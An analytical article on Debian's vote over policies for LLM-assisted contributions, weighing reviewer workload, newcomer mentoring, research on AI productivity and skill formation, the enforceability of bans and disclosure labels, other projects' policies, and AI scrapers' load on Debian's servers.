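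Hess also gave a current example. Modern programs often depend on hundreds of small libraries, and Guix, a newer distribution, can import these automatically from the package repositories of a dozen programming languages. Debian's policies make this hard to do with an ordinary program. Hess expected that someone might use LLMs to get around this without changing the policies. Debian would then depend on proprietary software for its development, and people would have even duller work than before.

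This argument has some merit, but the three lines are an awkward example of it. Hess himself says that removing them had already become impossible before anybody in Debian was using LLMs. The obstacle was getting people to agree, and the tedium of thousands of identical files was not enough to persuade them. Models could even help with the work of converting old packages once somebody has found a simpler way. For example, the contributor with the outdated build file could ask a model to reduce it to the three lines above.

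Benencia used his month of LLM-assisted work partly to make Debian smaller. He asked for the removal of an abandoned program and two libraries that shoelaces no longer needed, on the principle that "less is more". But removing things nobody needs is easier than inventing a replacement for something everybody still uses. Hess asks whether anyone would bother to write the next debhelper, and a model that writes the old kind of build file very well makes that less likely than a bad one does.

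## What does AI assistance do to reviewers and newcomers?

Hess was thinking of the work that people stop doing once a model can do it, but Geiger and Spreemann were more worried about the work that using models creates for others. In the rationale for Proposal G on Debian's ballot, Spreemann described an "asymmetry" between contributors who use generative AI to produce material and the people who have to deal with it. Spreemann expected this to erode members' trust in each other and respect for each other's time. Geiger wrote more bluntly in Proposal A that newcomers who submit LLM output strain their reviewers unnecessarily, which can lead to burnout, and that Debian does not exist to generate as much code as possible for "a shrinking number of human volunteers" to review.

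The argument is that a model makes a change much faster to produce but not much faster to check. The reviewer still has to work out what the change does and whether it is right, and in Debian the reviewer is usually another volunteer. An example with invented figures shows how the balance between the contributor's time and the reviewer's can shift. A typical fix takes a contributor two hours to write by hand, or 15 minutes to get from a model and another 30 to check. The reviewer needs half an hour whether the fix was written by hand, generated and checked, or generated and submitted unchecked.

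| How the contributor works | Time per fix | Fixes in eight hours | Review work for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 hours | 4 | 2 hours |
| With a model, without checking | 15 minutes | 32 | 16 hours |
| With a model, checking first | 45 minutes | about 10 | about 5 hours |

One reviewer can keep up with four contributors who write by hand and work the same hours as the reviewer, but a single contributor who submits unchecked LLM output keeps two reviewers busy. If contributors check the output first, as they would be expected to under Proposal E, most, but not all, of the extra review is avoided.

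Haber replies in Proposal E that the tools let volunteers spend "more of their limited time" on work that needs expertise, judgment, review and collaboration. The invented figures can support him too. A contributor who keeps sending four fixes can produce and check them in three hours, then use the other five to review ten fixes by other people. The effect on reviewers therefore largely depends on what contributors do with the time they save, and Proposal E doesn't oblige them to spend it on reviews.

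The calculation also doesn't apply to all of Debian, because nobody reviews packages that Developers upload for themselves beforehand. The review work falls to maintainers who receive patches, Developers who upload newcomers' packages, and the team that checks new packages. Pogorelec adds the security team, which reads patches for stable releases, and notes that after the vote all these people still have only the changed lines to judge from.

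Simon Richter considered two remedies in March. The first, requiring a second Developer to approve every contribution, would spread the checking more evenly, but Richter thought the extra work would cancel out any gain in efficiency, "at least until people start forming circles of mutual approval". The second, vetting people more strictly before they get upload rights, would make it harder to become a full member.

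### What happens to review when output rises

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what people do with the time they save by using AI. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can review before they are merged. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to double their output with AI within a year.

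The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, about 21% by the end compared with about 39% before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before, which is close to what Richter feared.

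The changes don't seem to have become much worse. The company did not undo a larger share of them, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they caution that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

Unlike Debian, the company pays its reviewers. A volunteer who finds twice as many patches waiting can stop reviewing. The company also put no limit on what developers spent on AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound. They could not assign the tools at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

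Developers' output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could have been chance. Many Debian packages date from long before 2022, so maintainers who adopt these tools may not speed up as much as the company's developers did.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied a much wider group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted everything from autocompletion to agents that work unattended made 180% more commits, the small sets of changes that programmers save as they work. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. App stores also gained new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase.

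Demirer and colleagues think that steps people still have to do, such as reviewing changes, hold back the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. In the standard formula with this elasticity, if code *C* and human effort *H* count equally, the finished output *Y* of one stage is:

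*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With *C* and *H* both at 1, *Y* is also 1. Doubling the code alone raises *Y* to about 1.21, and no amount of code can raise it above about 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration. If Debian works like this, many more AI-assisted patches would add only a little to what it ships, unless people also spent more time reviewing.

The GitHub figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Some of the extra code may have gone into experiments that nobody meant to release, and the study could measure quality only indirectly.

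Reviewers' extra load may also come mostly from a few people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for most of it. If the same is true in Debian, Proposal E's rule about discussing bulk changes beforehand may help reviewers more than a rule about every AI-assisted patch.

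### The reports that curl received

Volunteers have to read bug reports as well as patches, and the best-known example of a flood of reports comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Until the end of January 2026, curl paid people who found security holes in it. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, on a week that began with seven reports in 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none turned out to be a vulnerability, and it took the security team "a good while" to establish this.

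Stenberg had already tried several other remedies, according to LWN's coverage of a talk he gave. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped a little. In the end he stopped the payments to remove the incentive for badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

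This supports Spreemann's point about asymmetry, since a report that takes minutes to generate can occupy a whole team. But AI-assisted reports have also helped curl. By the time the payments ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), a collection of accounts of the decision. Since about March 2026, he says, the reports have been of high quality, though dealing with them has still been chaotic.

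A good report also takes up volunteers' time, because somebody has to understand the bug, fix it and publish a new version. But that work produces a fix that makes users safer, unlike a day spent proving that a reported vulnerability doesn't exist. As the tools improve, the complaint about wasted time therefore weakens, but the shortage of volunteers remains.

Debian doesn't pay for bug reports, so it lacks one of the causes of the flood at curl. How much of the rest applies is hard to say. None of the eight proposals gives a figure for how many AI-assisted patches or reports Debian receives, or how long people spend on them, and Geiger gave no figure for the decline in volunteers he described. The available evidence is indirect. There are about forty source packages for every Developer, and the queue of new packages was long enough that the DFSG Team built a tool to help shorten it. Reviewers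 were evidently short of time, but this doesn't show that LLMs were to blame. A count started now would be incomplete, because contributors don't have to disclose their use of AI.

### Richter's argument about newcomers

Richter also wrote in February that AI would be a bad fit for Debian even if it delivered everything its makers promised and its legal, environmental and economic problems were solved.

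According to Richter, Debian has traditionally gained its members by helping newcomers through small tasks. For example, a maintainer who could repair a broken watch file in five minutes might instead spend half an hour explaining what is wrong with a newcomer's first attempt. The newcomer needs less help with the next few files, then takes on harder work, and may after a few years be reviewing other people's packages. In a passage that Nussbaum quoted, Richter wrote that the value of such tasks is "not in the code created, but in the knowledge transfer", and suggested leaving some of them for people even if an AI agent could probably do them.

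Debian has organised such lessons. In August 2024 Tille, then project leader, started "Bug of the Day", originally to show newcomers how to fix bugs.

If the newcomer pastes the maintainer's comments into a model and sends back whatever it produces, Debian still gets its watch file, but the maintainer has spent half an hour teaching someone who was only passing messages on. The newcomer hasn't learned what the pattern in the file does, and, as Richter pointed out, the model learns nothing from the exchange. The maintainer could have prompted the model directly in less time. Geiger concluded in Proposal A that, in the long term, newcomers who depend on LLMs cannot replace a Developer who has burned out.

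Simple tasks also help Debian judge what people can do. Richter expected that newcomers using AI would send larger and more complex contributions, which would take longer to review but reveal less about the sender's own skills.

Debian examines people before making them Developers, including on details that debhelper normally hides. Richter thought it would be silly to have full members who are helpless with a `debian/rules` file of more than three lines. But he argued that if Debian officially allowed AI assistance, requiring applicants to manage without it would look even more arbitrary.

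He concluded that Debian should not accept AI-assisted contributions from newcomers. He was less concerned about experienced developers who could do the work unaided and reviewed the generated code thoroughly. He acknowledged that this would be difficult because Debian would have to decide who is "allowed" to use AI and justify the decision to everyone else. Whitton found the point about newcomers "very interesting" and thanked him for explaining it so well.

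None of the eight proposals treated newcomers and experienced packagers differently. Richter seconded Proposal A, but his argument, like Geiger's about newcomers' mistakes, gives little reason to extend the ban to experienced packagers.

### Will there still be something to learn?

Nussbaum took Richter to mean that AI would use up the simple tasks. He replied that Debian has so much to do, and so few new contributors, that this won't happen for the foreseeable future. That is probably true, but Richter answered that he had meant something else. A newcomer who has a model fix broken watch files won't learn how watch files work, however many are left to fix.

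Nussbaum's other, better reply was that AI could make harder tasks more accessible, for example by simplifying old code or improving tests and documentation. He thought it could also help newcomers find their way around a program. He mentioned Google's Code Wiki, which generates documentation from a code repository, and conceded that the result might be "slop" today but might already be better than some of Debian's own documentation.

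Richter didn't expect much from LLM-written documentation, because somebody would have to review it all. He argued that checking a long text about a program is much harder than writing one, since reviewers have to compare it with their own understanding of the program without mixing up the two. That difficulty is a serious obstacle to publishing the documentation, but it matters less if a newcomer privately uses the text as a first guide to unfamiliar code and then reads the code.

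Theodore Ts'o questioned whether newcomers need all the knowledge that Richter wanted to preserve. When compilers arrived, fewer programmers learned what only writing assembly language can teach. Ts'o was in one of the last classes at MIT required to build a computer from basic chips. Many people mourned the end of that requirement, but he has since mentored graduates who never built a computer and found them no worse as systems programmers.

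Ts'o was right that people can do good work without understanding every layer beneath it, and Debian accepts this to some extent by using debhelper. But programmers can ignore assembly language because compilers are so reliable that hardly anyone has to check their output. Packagers can't yet rely on a model that way. Under Proposal E, contributors are expected to understand and review what a model produces, so they still need the knowledge that, by Ts'o's comparison, they could do without. His comparison would be much stronger if models became as dependable at packaging as compilers are at translating code.

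### The skill-formation experiment

Nussbaum also referred Richter to an experiment on how AI affects learning, and disclosed that Anthropic paid its authors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that would write a full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

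The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's own summary. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill that reviewers depend on heavily. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

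Nussbaum drew attention to another part of the results. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the participants with the assistant into six patterns of use:

| What they did | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then worked to understand it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
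| Left the coding to the assistant | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Gradually handed over more of the work | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the assistant find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

These scores suggest that people can use a model and still learn, which supports Nussbaum's argument against a complete ban. But only about 26 people had the assistant, so each of the six groups was very small. They also chose how to use it, and those who tried to understand the code might have scored well anyway. Random assignment provides good evidence only for the overall result, which supports Richter.

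The experiment is fairly close to Debian's situation because most participants were experienced programmers learning something new, like a programmer who is new to packaging. But it measured what they knew right after a short task, not what they would have learned over a year with a maintainer asking them questions. The assistant is also old now, and current agents can do much more of a task without the user reading any code, so it has become easier to leave everything to the model.

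*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a later experiment with logic puzzles, gives weak evidence in the same direction. Participants who could not use AI improved their average score by 1.95 points between the first and last rounds. Those offered AI help at a high price improved by 1.66 points, while those offered it at a low price used more of it and improved by 1.32. The difference between the no-AI and low-price groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

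Richter replied that measuring understanding is the problem Debian has with newcomers. Shen and Tamkin had a quiz and a controlled setting in which nobody could cheat, and he thought Debian would find that hard to copy when it examines applicants. A maintainer can still ask a newcomer to explain or change a patch, but the newcomer can use a model for that too, and asking adds to the maintainer's work.

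### Whom would each policy put off?

Ts'o thought that keeping out newcomers who used AI would be "even more self-defeating" than letting them in. If Debian is short of future members, turning people away makes the shortage worse. Hertzog also expected that refusing LLMs completely would make it harder to attract contributors. He added that some existing members would probably stop contributing under a ban, and that others would probably leave if Debian accepted LLMs.

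He based this on conversations and expectations, not figures, and nobody knows how many potential contributors either policy would put off. What those people would do after joining also matters. A hundred people who each relay one patch from a model and then leave would add to Debian's review work without adding reviewers. Someone who starts with a model's help, gets curious about how packages work and stays for ten years would justify a lot of mentoring. Richter worries that the two look the same at first. He did not want to discourage people by rejecting their work, but he also did not want Debian's mentors to spend time on people who don't want mentoring.

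It isn't clear that AI helps beginners contribute more either. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in a study by Daniotti and colleagues, less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced programmers became more productive. The results run only to the end of 2024. At a company studied by He and colleagues, by contrast, junior and senior developers gained about equally.

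Volunteers also won't keep doing work they don't enjoy. Richter didn't understand why anyone would pay a service to take over the fun parts of free software and leave them with tedious ones such as reviews. Nussbaum replied that this depends on what people find fun. Some like solving hard technical problems, while others would rather build large and useful "castles" and care less about laying each brick. He admitted that AI could spoil the fun for the first group, but he thought Debian had many castles to build that were useful without being technically exciting, and that AI could make reviews less tedious too. Richter later wrote that he detested AI because it took over the fun of coding and left him with the kind of drudgery for which he used to charge higher consulting fees. He limits himself to an hour or two of code review a day at his job. At the company, AI reviews partly replaced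 human ones. In Debian, a maintainer who left a newcomer's patch to an automated reviewer would save time but might never get to know the newcomer.

Richter believed that accepting AI-assisted work would discourage contributors who couldn't afford AI services. Nussbaum agreed in principle, but said this wasn't really a problem yet because several providers offered enough free use for typical volunteer work. He acknowledged that this might change.

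Professional use can be very expensive. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Someone who fixes a few packages in the evenings needs far less, and a free quota may well be enough. That quota would cover little of the work of modernising 400 build files.

Under Proposal A, nobody could have used AI tools for direct contributions, so being able to pay for them would have given no advantage there. Under Proposal E, people without a subscription can contribute as before, and a small hand-written patch is still easy to review. They would be at a disadvantage only if maintainers came to expect the volume or speed that paid tools make possible.

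## Can a ban or a disclosure rule be enforced?

A maintainer who receives one of those 400 modernised build files can't tell from the file whether a person or an LLM wrote it, because a competent packager and a good model would produce nearly the same lines. Any rule about LLMs therefore depends heavily on contributors admitting when they used one. The proposers knew this, and three of them addressed it in very different ways.

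In the ballot text for Proposal A, Geiger acknowledged that enforcing a ban "could be a challenge". He called the ban a statement of intent and proposed no checks or penalties, trusting Debian's community "to adhere to it in good faith".

Bécue drew the opposite conclusion in Proposal D. He wrote that generative AI was "here to stay" and that banning it seemed "counter-productive and unenforceable", so his proposal made contributors responsible for their work instead. He still seconded Proposal A, perhaps so that Developers could vote on it.

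To enforce Proposal C, Jackson wanted "swift and proportionate disciplinary action" against anyone who broke its rules, but he didn't explain how anyone would establish that a breach had happened.

### Is unenforceability a good objection?

Bécue's objection also applies to parts of his own proposal. Proposal D would have barred contributors from giving embargoed security reports to cloud-based AI, but a Developer who pastes a report into a chatbot leaves even less evidence in Debian than one who uploads a generated patch. The rule is still worth having, because most people who know about it will follow it. Whitton made the same argument in February about undetectable refactoring.

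Debian also trusts what contributors say about licensing and authorship. The signature on an upload shows whose key approved the package, not who wrote it. But Debian has better grounds for trusting those statements than it would have for trusting contributors to follow a ban on LLMs. If someone copies code and claims to have written it, anybody who recognises the original years later can prove the copying, while a generated build file usually has no original to find. Contributors would also have more reason to break a ban, since using a model can save them hours and they gain little by stating the wrong licence.

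LWN readers discussing GCC's policy argued about whether rules on LLM use mainly bind honest people. The blog post *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* quotes one of them, quotemstr: "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." Another, dskoll, thought that people who deliberately break rules "eventually slip up". The blogger adds that rule-breakers would have to answer questions about code they didn't write and keep their story consistent for years.

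That is plausible for a newcomer who can't explain their own watch file. It is much less plausible for an experienced Developer who generates a patch and checks every line, because they can truthfully answer every question about it except how they wrote it. Developers can also upload to their own packages without review. A ban would therefore be harder to enforce against the people with the most access than against newcomers. Geiger and Richter might accept that, since they worried most about newcomers, but A was meant to apply equally to everyone.

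The importance of secret LLM use depends on the purpose of the ban. A ban meant to spare reviewers could remove most of the extra work if four out of five people obeyed it, unless those who disobeyed sent most of the patches. If the ban is meant to assure users that people wrote all of Debian's own software, a few secret breaches make that assurance false, and nobody knows which packages they affect.

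The stronger part of Bécue's objection is that a ban would be "counter-productive". Someone who uses a model despite a ban has a good reason to hide it from the reviewer, who might have checked the patch differently had they known. A ban does this harm only if people would have disclosed their use when it was allowed.

### Can people or programs recognise AI-written code?

The same blog post quotes alx.manpages, who maintains manual pages and has enforced a rule of this kind. He finds it "easy to tell when a non-regular contributor has used AI" for anything non-trivial. His experience is relevant, but he only knows about the cases he noticed. His claim also leaves out regular contributors and trivial changes, which account for a good deal of Debian's packaging work. Ts'o thought it would have been very hard to recognise the LLM's part in the 61 kernel patches if their developer hadn't disclosed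 it.

Software doesn't reliably identify LLM-written code either. In a study presented in 2025, Hyunjae Suh and colleagues tested existing detectors on source code and found that they all performed poorly. The best detector the researchers built reached an F1 score of about 83 out of 100. This score combines the share of AI-written samples that a detector finds with the share of samples it flags that are AI-written. The models they tested are now old, and a Debian patch may be only a few lines long or half rewritten by hand, which gives a detector less evidence.

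An example with invented figures shows why even a fairly good detector would be dangerous as a basis for discipline. Suppose contributors send 1,000 patches, of which models wrote 100. A detector finds 80 of those but also flags 5% of the 900 human patches:

80 correct accusations + 45 false ones = 125 accusations

More than a third of the accused would be innocent. Researchers estimating how common AI-written code is can correct for a known error rate, but moderators can't do this when deciding whether a particular person broke a rule.

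Enforcement is the main weakness of Jackson's approach. Moderators could act quickly in obvious cases, such as a bug report that still contains a chatbot's opening pleasantries. In most other cases, they would have only their own suspicion and the contributor's denial. Disciplining people on that basis would punish some contributors unfairly, but moderators would rarely act if they waited for proof.

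### From "must" to "appreciate"

A disclosure rule is less demanding than a ban, since people can obey it and still use the tool. Jackson's rule in C was the strictest because it said any use of LLMs "must" be disclosed, while Nussbaum and Bécue wrote "should" in B and D.

Developers know the difference between "must" and "should" from Debian Policy, where breaking a "must" generally makes a package unfit for release, while ignoring a "should" is normally a bug but not necessarily a serious one. None of the proposals adopts these definitions, but Developers would probably have read the proposals with them in mind. Under B or D, a maintainer could reasonably have complained about a missing label, but it's doubtful that anyone could have punished the contributor for it.

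Haber and Frost only encouraged disclosure in E and F, and Levsen only wrote in H that "we appreciate" it, so an unlabelled patch breaks no rule in any of the three texts. Debian could still object if a contributor lied to a maintainer who asked, whatever its policy on LLMs.

The condition that triggers disclosure matters as much as the verb. For his February draft, Nussbaum drew on Fedora's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, under which people "MUST disclose" AI use when the significant part of a contribution comes from a tool without changes. They "SHOULD disclose" other uses where this might be useful. Nussbaum kept Fedora's first condition, softened "must" to "should" and left out the other uses. He then changed the rule again before the vote:

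| | Nussbaum's February draft | Proposal B on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| **When to disclose** | A significant portion comes from a tool "without manual modification" | A tool "generated or substantially assisted" a significant portion |
| **Emails and bug discussions** | A separate rule: clearly label AI-generated content | The same rule as for code |
| **Suggested label for messages** | A disclaimer or a tag such as `[AI-Generated]` | Any form "clearly visible to the intended audience" |
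| **Reason given** | Respect for members who want to avoid AI-generated content | None |

The ballot version is harder to apply than the draft. People usually know whether they have changed a tool's output, but it's less clear whether a model has "substantially assisted" someone who asked it why a package fails to build, read the answer and wrote the fix themselves.

Bécue also tried to deal with tools that people hardly notice. Many code editors suggest the rest of a line as the programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. Some of these suggestions come from a list of known names and others from a model. Bécue gave Copilot's tab completion as an example of something contributors might use without realising that it relies on generative AI. He therefore trusted them to judge when the rule applied, and advised them to add a label when in doubt.

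This is sensible, but it can't help someone who doesn't know that a model is involved, because they won't be in doubt. Under C, the same person would have broken the Code of Conduct by pressing Tab, because Jackson's rule covered "any use" and his provision for exceptions applied only to the rule on messages.

### Commit labels and the Linux kernel's rule

The usual place for a label is the commit message, the note that programmers attach to each commit in Git. Standard lines at the end of the message, which Git calls trailers, record facts in a form that programs can read. The message for the modernised build file might look like this:

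```
Modernise debian/rules

Replace commands that debhelper no longer supports.

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Jane Example
```

Anyone with a copy of the Git repository can list every commit with an "Assisted-by" line. But the source package that a Debian maintainer uploads doesn't normally contain the Git history. Someone working from the package alone would see a label only if the maintainer had also put it in the changelog, which Bécue named as another suitable place.

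The example follows the format in the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance, which kernel developers revised in the summer of 2026. Contributors should write "Assisted-by: LLM" and may add the names of specialised analysis tools, but they shouldn't list basic tools such as editors and compilers. AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, because whoever adds it certifies that they have the right to submit the code, and only a human can legally certify this. The guidance also uses "should" for the AI label, although kernel developers call the label a requirement.

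When Zacchiroli recommended the kernel's guidance to Debian in February, it required the label to name the tool and model version, as in "Claude:claude-3-opus". On 1 July, Christian Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed a generic label, because he thought reviewers would still know from it to take special care. The eventual change describes model names as adding "little or no useful information" and as free advertising for proprietary software companies.

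Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement. He argued that not everybody followed it and that it was unclear why the kernel collected the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, replied that he didn't care about statistics or what was on the label, but needed to know how to review a patch. He said he could ask anyone he suspected of leaving the label out, and "if they lie, well, that's on them".

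Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed the generic version on 22 July but was nervous about applying it without a consensus. He noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels from patches before accepting them, which "would seem to undermine the whole policy". So a disclosure rule can fail even when contributors obey it. In the replies, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the model had done, for example "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would give a reviewer more information than the product's name.

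### What is disclosure for?

A generic label is enough to direct review, which was Kroah-Hartman's purpose. In Debian, it could prompt a maintainer to run the watch file and compare `debian/copyright` with the upstream source. Geiger expected generated packages to have errors in these two files.

Other people want disclosure so that they can avoid AI-generated work. Frost gave this reason in F, as Nussbaum had in February. A tag in an email's subject line works best for this purpose, because a mail program can filter the message before anyone reads it. Hertzog wanted Debian to clarify after the vote that each maintainer or team may forbid AI-assisted contributions in their own part of the project. They can enforce such a ban reliably only if contributors disclose their AI use, but contributors have a reason to stop labelling their patches if maintainers reject every labelled one. At curl,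 people stopped admitting AI use on the form after only a few reports.

Labels could also help Debian trace affected code if the law changes, but the kernel's new format, "Assisted-by: LLM", is poorly suited to this because it doesn't show which company's model was used. B left the form of the label to contributors, so Debian would have had the model's name for only some contributions.

In February, Haber suggested committing the raw LLM output separately. This would have provided far more information than a label, and nobody would have had to decide what counts as "substantial". It would work for the build file, where a model writes one draft and a person revises it. It would work less well for a coding agent, which may rewrite a file 20 times while the user corrects it, leaving no single raw version. The extra commit could also cause a copyright problem. If the model copied a function and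 the contributor noticed and replaced it, the copy would remain in the published history.

### Stigma, vague thresholds and false security

One argument against labels is that they can affect how people treat the labelled work. In July 2026, contributors to GHC, the main Haskell compiler, debated their own disclosure policy. Moritz (2026) asked an opponent whether LLM-assisted work was acceptable if the contributor met all the policy's other conditions. If it wasn't, he wrote, disclosure was "no longer merely about provenance", because it marked work that the project didn't regard as fully acceptable.

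Frost tried to prevent this in F by calling disclosure a courtesy that did not subject AI-assisted work to "different technical or procedural standards". But Kroah-Hartman wants the label so that he can evaluate such patches differently. If the label is meant to direct review, Debian can hardly promise labelled work the same scrutiny, though it can still promise to hold that work to the same standard.

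Vague thresholds are a more practical problem. Terms such as "significant", "substantial" and "meaningful" are common in open-source policies, and two careful people can apply them differently to the same patch. The Godot game engine project has tried to define "substantial" code by its length, its complexity, the contributor's experience and the risk of merging it, and presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial. That rule would exempt much of Debian's packaging work, including the three-line `debian/rules` file.

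A disclosure rule can also give reviewers false confidence in unlabeled patches, which helps contributors who break the rule. And a label doesn't show whether the contributor tested the patch. The Linux kernel project tells AI assistants to say if they couldn't build or test a fix, because maintainers waste too much time on untested ones. That statement is probably more useful to a reviewer than knowing only that a model was involved.

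### What do other projects require?

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) searched 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 118 policies on AI-assisted contributions. Of these, 78% allowed such work and 22% discouraged it, while 51% required disclosure. The 51% figure is probably too high, because one of their examples of required disclosure is Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, whose policy only encourages it.

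Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, extended the search to 2,000 repositories and added 36 well-known projects and organisations. (Zacchiroli had seconded Proposal B.) They classified 281 policies by hand:

| What the policy requires or allows | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
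| Requires disclosure | 48.8% |
| States that disclosure is not required | 4.6% |
| Gives no guidance on disclosure | 46.6% |

Like most of the policies, Proposal E allows AI-assisted code, but it is among the few that say contributors don't have to disclose it. In practice it resembles the many policies that don't mention disclosure. The percentages are shares of the policies found, and the search found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories, about one in eight, so most popular projects apparently had no written rule.

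The policies were stricter about communication than about code. For communication, 27.8% forbade AI and 13.9% permitted it. Jackson's rule on human-written messages was therefore less unusual than it may have looked on Debian's ballot.

Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions. Nearly half were closing pull requests with little or no review, and about a fifth were banning or blocking users. Many of these measures target visibly bad work, which a maintainer can judge without proving where it came from. Under the policy of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, contributors face no penalty for using AI, but maintainers may reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use. This makes enforcement easier at the risk of rejecting honest people's work. The testing tool Vitest is gentler with submissions that seem fully automated. Maintainers label them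 "maybe automated", and the submissions close after three days unless a real person responds.

### Do contributors comply?

The little available evidence suggests that disclosure is rare. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined public records from 11 quantum-computing projects and eight other scientific Python projects. In the median quantum project, contributors disclosed AI use in only 0.43% of pull requests in 2026, compared with 4.56% in the median project of the other group. All eight projects in that group ask for disclosure in the form contributors fill in, while only three of the 11 quantum projects do. Asking may therefore help, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

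The researchers treat these figures as a lower bound on actual AI use. They aren't compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the remaining pull requests involved AI. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 30% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026, which makes it likely that many contributors don't disclose. But a project counts as an adopter even if only a few of its changes come from an agent, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

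Some contributors leave out labels because a project tells them to. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) analysed projects' instruction files for coding agents. Among those with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting the AI and 3.5% required it. For pull requests, more required disclosure (nearly 6%) than prohibited it (1.9%). A project may ban credit for reasons other than hiding AI use. The Python library Requests, for example, tells contributors to remove labels that name an LLM as co-author and to "take full ownership of every line".

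A high count can also be misleading. In one of the scientific projects, half of all commits in 2026 carried a disclosure, but one maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 labelled commits. If Debian counted labels under Proposal E, the total might reflect the habits of a few conscientious maintainers more than how much of its work involves LLMs.

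## Should Debian refuse LLMs because of the harm done in building and running them?

Matthew Vernon (2026), who later seconded Proposal H, wrote in reply to Nussbaum's February draft that it played down the ethics of using generative AI. Vernon argued that Debian should take a clear stand against these tools because of how the companies behind them behave. Honest labels and careful review would not resolve this objection, which would apply even if every AI-assisted patch were lawful and free of bugs.

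Vernon, Jackson and Levsen made four main charges against AI companies: they overload public websites to collect training data, use authors' work without regard to its licence, harm the climate with their data centres, and make people dependent on businesses that don't deserve trust. Jackson's longer list in Proposal C also includes fraud, economic bubbles and hazards to users' mental health. He concluded that ethical and safe use of the technology is "almost impossible". The evidence for the four charges varies a lot, and so does what Debian could do about them.

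### What scrapers did to Debian's servers

A scraper is a program that downloads web pages in bulk. Site owners can publish a robots.txt file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. In January 2026, Steve McIntyre wrote that AI scrapers ignored these files, so administrators had begun blocking whole ranges of internet addresses. The scrapers then switched to networks of home connections, which are hard to block without also blocking real people.

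In the same thread, the administrator of a small wiki explained why this traffic does so much damage. He wouldn't have minded if the bots had only downloaded every page. But a wiki can also show the difference between any two versions of a page, and the bots asked for every combination. A page with 100 versions has this many pairs:

100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950

The server has to work out each comparison, though hardly any human reader would ever want most of them.

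Debian's services have similar weaknesses. Philipp Kern (2026), in *What is happening with this "connection verification"?*, described three. The web server ran out of capacity to accept connections. Some services, including the bug tracker, start a new process for every request, which is slow. Some requests, such as finding who last changed each line of a file, take a lot of work to answer. Debian's administrators put extra servers in front of the affected sites, and a visitor's browser now has to solve a small calculation in JavaScript to get a cookie that lets it in. Search engines can't pass this test and "loudly complain", so the administrators also have to keep a list of well-behaved bots to let through.

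Kern hoped this would end the constant updating of firewall rules. He also questioned how far Debian should go in making its services faster, since the extra capacity would mostly serve requests that no human sees.

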